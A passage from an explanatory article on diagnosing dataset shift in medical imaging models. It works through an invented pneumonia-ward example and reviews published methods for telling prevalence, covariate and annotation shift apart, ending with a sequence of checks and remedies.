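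3. The development data contain P_dev(Y|X) and P_dev(X|Y), but these apply to the new patients only if something has stayed the same.
4. Different assumptions about what has stayed the same give different answers from the same films.

Estimates of how many patients have pneumonia can differ widely depending on which distribution is assumed to have stayed the same. Suppose 250 films in 1,000 are now hazy, up from 200. If P(X|Y) has stayed the same, 175 patients have pneumonia, as in the earlier outbreak. If P(Y|X) has stayed the same, about 119 patients have it (40% of the 250 with hazy films and 2.5% of the 750 with clear films). Collecting more unlabelled films would not help determine which figure is correct.

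If the alert rate changes, P(X) must have changed, because the model is fixed. But P(X) can also change without affecting the alert rate. For example, if halving prevalence to 5% cut true alerts from 90 to 45 while false alerts rose from 90 to 135, the total would still be 180.

Unlabelled films can sometimes rule out label shift but not covariate shift, which is compatible with any new mix of familiar films. Under label shift, the new mix can differ from the old only in the proportion of films with pneumonia. To check for this, Lipton and colleagues weight each old patient by the estimated change in the frequency of that patient's diagnosis, then compare the weighted average of the image features with the average among new patients. If label shift has occurred, the two averages should differ by no more than sampling error.

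The check needs more detail than a single alert rate, so the next table divides the model's scores into low, middle and high bands. In development, 10% of pneumonia patients have low scores, 20% middle and 70% high, compared with 90%, 8% and 2% of other patients (invented figures). A middle or high score triggers an alert. The extra false alerts in the look-alike ward all have middle scores, and the new disease produces the same scores as pneumonia.

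| Films per 1,000 | Development | Outbreak | Look-alike films | New disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low score | 820 | 740 | 740 | 740 |
| Middle score | 92 | 104 | 172 | 104 |
| High score | 88 | 156 | 88 | 156 |

No prevalence of pneumonia would produce the look-alike ward's scores, so the hospital can rule out label shift there. But it can't distinguish the new disease from the outbreak. Even the look-alike ward's scores would be consistent with label shift if 12 of its 80 extra alerts had middle scores and 68 had high ones.

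Finer bands would help only up to a point. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) prove that no single score can distinguish all changes if different inputs can receive the same score. Moving probability between inputs that share a score changes the population but leaves the distribution of scores unchanged. This can be done in more than one way, so different changes can produce the same distribution of scores.

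Jaziri and colleagues also found this problem in practice, using everyday photographs. Common detectors separated familiar from unfamiliar images well, but their scores were poor at distinguishing kinds of unfamiliar image. Their alternative uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. It records several measures of similarity as the model reconstructs the input at different noise levels. This distinguishes more kinds of change, but the study does not cover label shift. The method would presumably still miss a new disease that looked just like pneumonia.

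### A pipeline that needs no diagnoses

*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* describes the most developed attempt to identify which change has occurred without labels for the new images. It combines two tests that are sensitive to different changes. Both compare the new images with a reference set of labelled images from the model's validation data.

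The output test compares the model's predicted probabilities for each class, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The feature test compares summaries of the images themselves. These come from an encoder, a separate network that learned from unlabelled images and therefore doesn't concentrate on the disease. The distance between the two sets of features is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

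MMD² = average similarity within the old set + average similarity within the new set − 2 × average similarity between the sets.

If both sets come from the same population, this value is close to zero. To judge whether a larger value could be due to chance, the researchers repeatedly shuffle the images between the sets and recalculate it.

The pipeline then works as follows:

1. Run both tests, with a stricter significance level to allow for the number of comparisons. If nothing differs, report no shift.
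2. Otherwise, estimate the new prevalence from the model's outputs, assuming label shift.
3. Resample the reference set to match that prevalence.
4. Repeat the feature test. If the difference is no longer significant, report prevalence shift alone.
5. If it is still significant, repeat the output test. If the outputs differed before the matching but no longer do, report both prevalence and covariate shift. In all other cases, report covariate shift alone.

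The researchers simulated shifts in chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. For the chest X-rays, they raised the prevalence of pneumonia from 4% to 20% or 30%, or changed the proportion of women or of images from one of two scanners. With 1,000 chest X-rays, the feature test detected 65% of the prevalence shifts and all of the sex and scanner shifts. The output test detected an average of 60% across the three kinds of shift, and the two tests combined detected nearly 100%. According to the longer version of *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, the output test detected fewer than 5% of the sex shifts in chest X-rays.

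Naming the shift was harder than detecting it. With 500 test images, the pipeline correctly identified 91% of prevalence shifts and 87% of covariate shifts on average. When the proportion of women and the prevalence changed together, it recognised 75% of the cases as mixed. (For mammography, the test sets contained 250 examinations of four images each.)

These rates come from favourable conditions. The researchers created each shift by resampling existing archives, so nothing changed except what they chose to change, and a rise in prevalence from 4% to 20% is large. The matching step also shrinks the reference set. A set of 2,000 chest X-rays with 4% pneumonia contains 80 positive images. To reach 20% without using any image twice, the pipeline must discard all but about 320 of the negative ones. With only about 400 reference images left, the second feature test may miss a real difference,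 and the pipeline would then wrongly attribute the whole change to prevalence.

The rule classifies the outbreak correctly but can misclassify the look-alike ward. If the extra alerts in that ward have scores that make it pass the label-shift check, the estimated prevalence is 20%. Matching to that prevalence removes the difference in outputs but not the difference in features, so the rule gives a verdict of mixed shift even though prevalence hasn't changed. With the scores in the table, the outputs would still differ after matching, and the verdict would correctly be covariate shift alone.

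The pipeline has no category for unknown classes. In the new-disease ward, it would report a mixed shift if the encoder's features distinguished the new disease from pneumonia, and a prevalence shift if they didn't. Either result would give the hospital a reason to raise every patient's predicted odds of pneumonia.

"Covariate shift" is a broad category here too. It includes changes of scanner, and no step checks whether P(Y|X) has stayed fixed, so that result alone doesn't justify importance weighting. The researchers acknowledge that the pipeline cannot distinguish a change in patients from a change in equipment, and suggest adding recorded data such as age and sex. They also propose running it continuously on recent images. A weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would give two or three false alarms a year even if nothing had changed, so a single positive result should prompt an investigation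 rather than an automatic correction.

### What confirmed diagnoses add

Doctors could tell the three wards apart by confirming the diagnoses of 100 patients chosen at random from those with alerts. About 69 would have pneumonia in the outbreak ward and about 35 in each of the others, with a margin of error of about 9. To distinguish the other two wards, doctors would also need to record what the patients without pneumonia have, because the two wards would look the same if the records contained only "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". In the new-disease ward, about 35 of the 100 would have the unfamiliar disease.

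Patients have to be chosen at random. If doctors confirm only the cases that puzzle them, the sample will contain too many unusual ones. A second random sample, of patients without alerts, is needed to estimate how many cases the model misses.

If a hospital has the diagnoses, it can also compare the films within each diagnosis, which tests the label-shift assumption directly. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026) provide free software, *dashi*, for such comparisons on tabular health data or on numerical summaries of images and text. The software measures the difference between two distributions with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

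For the hazy and clear films, the distances are:

| Compared with development | All patients | With pneumonia | Without pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak (label shift) | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Hazy films double (covariate shift) | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The zeros show that the change is a label shift, while the overall distance alone could have come from either change. The software first reduces data with many variables to two or three dimensions so that people can inspect the results visually. Fernández-Narro and colleagues accept that this may lose some of the original variation, so a small distance doesn't guarantee that nothing has changed.

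### Dividing up a change in performance

Labels also let us estimate how much each change contributed to a model's errors. The simplest method compares three error rates: the old rate, the new rate, and the rate that the new mix of films would produce if each kind of film had kept its old error rate. The difference between the old rate and the hypothetical rate is the effect of the change in P(X), and the difference between the hypothetical rate and the new rate is the effect of the change in P(Y|X). Economists have long used a similar method, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, to break down income gaps between groups, as *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* points out.

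Starting the same calculation from diagnoses instead of films separates the effect of P(Y) from that of P(X|Y). For example, the rule that raises an alert for every hazy film makes 140 errors per 1,000 patients in development.

| Extra errors per 1,000 patients | Hazy films double (covariate shift) | Outbreak (label shift) |
|---|---|---|
| Total | +115 | +5 |
| Split by film: effect of P(X) | +115 | +29 |
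| Split by film: effect of P(Y∣X) | 0 | −24 |
| Split by diagnosis: effect of P(Y) | +5 | +5 |
| Split by diagnosis: effect of P(X∣Y) | +110 | 0 |

Under covariate shift, one of the effects is zero only if the errors are split by film, and under label shift, only if they are split by diagnosis. An analyst who split the outbreak's errors by film would find two large and opposite effects, and might report a concept shift when a prior-odds correction could have dealt with the change. Both splits are therefore worth calculating. The total can also be small when the changes behind it are large, as it is here.

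For the three-part split described earlier, Cai and colleagues represent the shared films by a population S, in which each kind of film has a frequency proportional to

p_dev(x) · p_dep(x) / [p_dev(x) + p_dep(x)].

This is close to zero for any film that is rare in either population. If R_dev(x) and R_dep(x) are the average losses for old and new patients with film x, the change in loss is

(E_S[R_dev] − E_dev[R_dev]) + E_S[R_dep − R_dev] + (E_dep[R_dep] − E_S[R_dep]).

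The middle term is the effect of the change in P(Y|X), and the outer two are the effect of the change in P(X). When hazy films double, 28% of the films in S are hazy, and the three terms are 46, 0 and 69 extra errors. Cai and colleagues warn that the division between the two outer terms can be arbitrary. Here both come from the same increase in hazy films, so only their sum, 115, is informative. Replacing the film with the diagnosis throughout turns the method into a test for label shift.

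Average performance can also hide groups of patients for whom the model has become much worse. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* presents a method that first tests whether either kind of shift has caused a large drop in performance in any subgroup, then looks for the variables responsible. The search works best when a few variables explain the drop, because testing each additional variable requires more labelled patients.

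Another approach is to apply a correction and measure how much performance returns. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* reports a case where correcting for covariate or label shift helped little, while updating the model's use of six features recovered the whole loss. This suggests a change in P(Y|X). But a correction can also fail because the sample is small, so a failed correction is weaker evidence than a successful one.

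None of these methods has a term for an unknown class. The model makes 100 errors per 1,000 patients in the outbreak ward, the same as in development, and 180 in the look-alike ward. It also makes 180 in the ward with the new disease if the records list patients who have that disease as "no pneumonia". Splitting the errors by diagnosis then attributes the extra 80 in both the look-alike and new-disease wards to a change in P(X|Y).

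### A breast cancer model in a second cohort

Real changes are rarely this simple. In *Domain generalisation challenges in breast cancer molecular classification using foundation models*, Fernandez-Romero, Ramos-Berciano and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict molecular features of breast tumours from microscope slides. They trained on slides from 1,079 patients in one public collection and tested on slides from 120 patients in another. The 11 classes were five tumour subtypes and a positive and a negative result for each of three receptors.

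The loss in performance varied greatly between classes. In the second collection, the models' F1 score for the "HER2-enriched" subtype fell to zero, while performance for HER2-negative tumours fell by 2%. The researchers tested which characteristics of a class were associated with a large relative loss. The distance between the class's average image features in the two collections explained 58% of the variation between classes, and the benefit from standardising the stain colours explained 48%. Together they explained 80%. The change in the class's prevalence explained 3%, which was not significant.

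The 80% figure describes differences between 11 classes, so it doesn't mean that staining and image features caused 80% of the lost performance. Six of the classes form three mirrored pairs, such as HER2-positive and HER2-negative, so the two classes in each pair don't provide independent evidence. Fernandez-Romero and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

The stain correction is the more direct test because it changes the suspected cause. It altered performance by between −0.05 and +0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and did not improve it for the HER2-enriched subtype. Differences in staining may matter, but this correction didn't remove the loss in performance. The benefit also depends on performance in the second collection, which is used to calculate the loss that the benefit is supposed to explain.

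The researchers call the main factors covariate shift, as is common in imaging. But their distance compares images within the same class, so it measures a change in P(X|Y). Such a change is evidence against pure label shift, but it can't show whether tumours, slide preparation or labelling differed. Prevalence may also matter more than the regression suggests, since F1 and the precision-recall measure used for the receptors both depend on it.

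### A screening model eight years later

The breast-screening model that Kelly and colleagues tested initially flagged about 11.9% of women across the two screening services. After about two weeks, outcomes weren't yet available, so the researchers used the share flagged to decide whether to change the threshold.

An increase in cancer can't explain the figure. In the older data from five services, the model's sensitivity was 91% and its specificity 94%, counting only cancers found at screening. With those values, the confusion-matrix estimator implies that about 7% of the women had cancer. The readers found it in 73 of 9,266, or 0.8%. At that rate, the model should have flagged about 6.6% of the women. Nearly all the extra alerts were therefore for women in whom the readers found no cancer, which resembles the look-alike ward rather than the outbreak.

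Kelly and colleagues name newer machines, a different mix of women and changes in how readers worked as probable causes of the rise. If the two services had used only the newer Hologic machine, with its earlier rate of 10.9%, the machines alone could account for most of the rise. That would be an upper limit on the machines' effect, and the women scanned on newer machines may have differed in other ways.

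The AUROC hadn't fallen, so changing the threshold was a reasonable remedy whichever was the main cause. The aim was for the model to flag at most two percentage points more women than the first reader did. After the adjustment, the gap was 2.0 points at one service and 5.3 at the other. The number of women flagged also varied considerably from week to week, so two weeks is a short period for setting a threshold.

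Comparing the model with readers is also difficult because readers change too. Kelly and colleagues found that readers had become more specific, especially at one service. If readers recall fewer women, the model's target falls even when the women and their images are the same. Readers' decisions also affect which cancers the study can count. A cancer that the model flags and readers miss appears as a false alert until someone diagnoses it.

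### When the labels have changed

Annotation shift, a change in how people label the same image, can make a model appear to fail when neither the model nor the patients have changed.

Suppose a hospital starts recording pneumonia only when a laboratory test is positive. In this invented example, it would previously have recorded 100 cases per 1,000 patients, but 30 of those no longer qualify, and the model flags 25 of the 30. Recorded prevalence falls to 7%, and only 65 of the 180 alerts now count as correct, or 36%, almost the same as in the look-alike ward. The films and the alert rate are unchanged, which helps distinguish this change from a real fall in prevalence. If prevalence had really fallen to 7% and the films within each diagnosis looked the same, the model would have raised only 156 alerts.

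The clue isn't conclusive, because a real fall in prevalence could coincide with an increase in look-alike films. Ianatchkova (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework for Annotation Shift in Cross-Domain Machine Learning*, also argues that a change in P(Y|X) doesn't by itself show that labelling has changed. She distinguishes the patient's true state from the recorded label and defines annotation shift as a change in P(recorded label | true state). A radiologist who applies the same standard may still label films differently because a new scanner makes the same disease look different, and changing the labelling guidelines would not fix that.

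One framework trains a separate model on each hospital's labels and tests both models at both hospitals. If hospital B defines the disease more strictly, a model trained at hospital A will predict more disease at B than B's labels show, and a model trained at B will predict less disease at A than A's labels show. The framework measures this as the share of predictions that are too high minus the share that are too low. If the result is positive for one model at the other hospital and negative for the reverse, this suggests that the hospitals define the disease differently.

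Ianatchkova tested the idea on simulated data in which disease severity follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. In one simulation, the second hospital lowers its cut-off by 0.7. In another, it keeps the cut-off but its patients' average severity is 0.7 higher. Either change raises the share of positive labels from 50% to about 76%, so that share can't be used to distinguish the two changes. They can be distinguished by the errors, which reversed direction strongly when the cut-off moved but showed only a weak and fairly symmetric pattern when the patients were sicker.

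Simulating a change in how severity appears in the input produced errors that partly resembled those from moving the cut-off. A classifier could distinguish the two hospitals' inputs in that simulation, but not when only the cut-off had changed. Ianatchkova concludes that annotation shift can't be identified from the observed data alone if such a difference can't be removed without also removing signs of disease. Her test is also better suited to consistent differences in standards than to a general loss of reliability, which doesn't necessarily push errors in one direction.

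A more direct test is to have the same doctors label a mixture of old and new films under one definition, without knowing whether each film is old or new. If their labels disagree with the recorded ones more often for the new films, or in a different direction, recording practice has probably changed. A biopsy or later follow-up is better still, since it doesn't depend on how anyone reads the film.

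### The order of checks

The cheapest checks come first, and each later one depends on the earlier ones:

1. **Look for recorded changes.** New scanners, software updates, referral rules, diagnosis codes and methods of data extraction may explain the problem immediately.
2. **Compare the films and outputs with the reference set.** Do this separately for each scanner and age group, since a change confined to one scanner points to the equipment.
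3. **Test whether a change in prevalence fits.** Estimate the new prevalence, match the old data to it and see which differences remain.
4. **Confirm diagnoses in random samples.** Include patients with and without alerts, and record the full diagnosis so that unknown conditions become visible.
5. **Check the labels.** Have the same doctors relabel old and new films under one definition.
6. **Divide up the change in performance.** Split it both by film and by diagnosis, because either split can mislead on its own.

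The labels need checking before the errors are attributed to different types of shift, because a change in labelling would otherwise look like a change in P(Y|X). If patients may be at risk, doctors can review the model's results before the cause is known.

| Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Films look the same within each diagnosis, but prevalence has changed | Correct the prior odds |
| The same film carries the same risk, but the mix of films has changed | Keep the probabilities; use weights to estimate performance, and collect more of any films that were rare in development |
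| A scanner or software change has moved the scores but preserved their ranking | Align the scores or reset the threshold for that equipment |
| A scanner or software change has damaged the ranking | Stop using the model on that equipment until developers have adapted it |
| The same film carries a different risk, and the labels are comparable | Collect new labels, look for missing inputs and retrain |
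| Doctors or records label the same patients differently | Agree on a definition and relabel before judging the model |
| Patients have conditions outside the model's list | Refer them to a doctor, add a way to reject such cases and consider training a new class |

When several changes have occurred, the hospital should correct for prevalence last, because the estimate is valid only if the other problems have been solved. In the new-disease ward, removing the 100 patients with the new disease leaves 170 alerts among 900 patients. The estimator then gives a prevalence of 11.1%, which is correct because 100 of those 900 patients have pneumonia. In the look-alike ward, a labelled sample would show that specificity had fallen from 90% to about 81%. The formula then gives a prevalence of 10% from the same 260 alerts when the new specificity is used.
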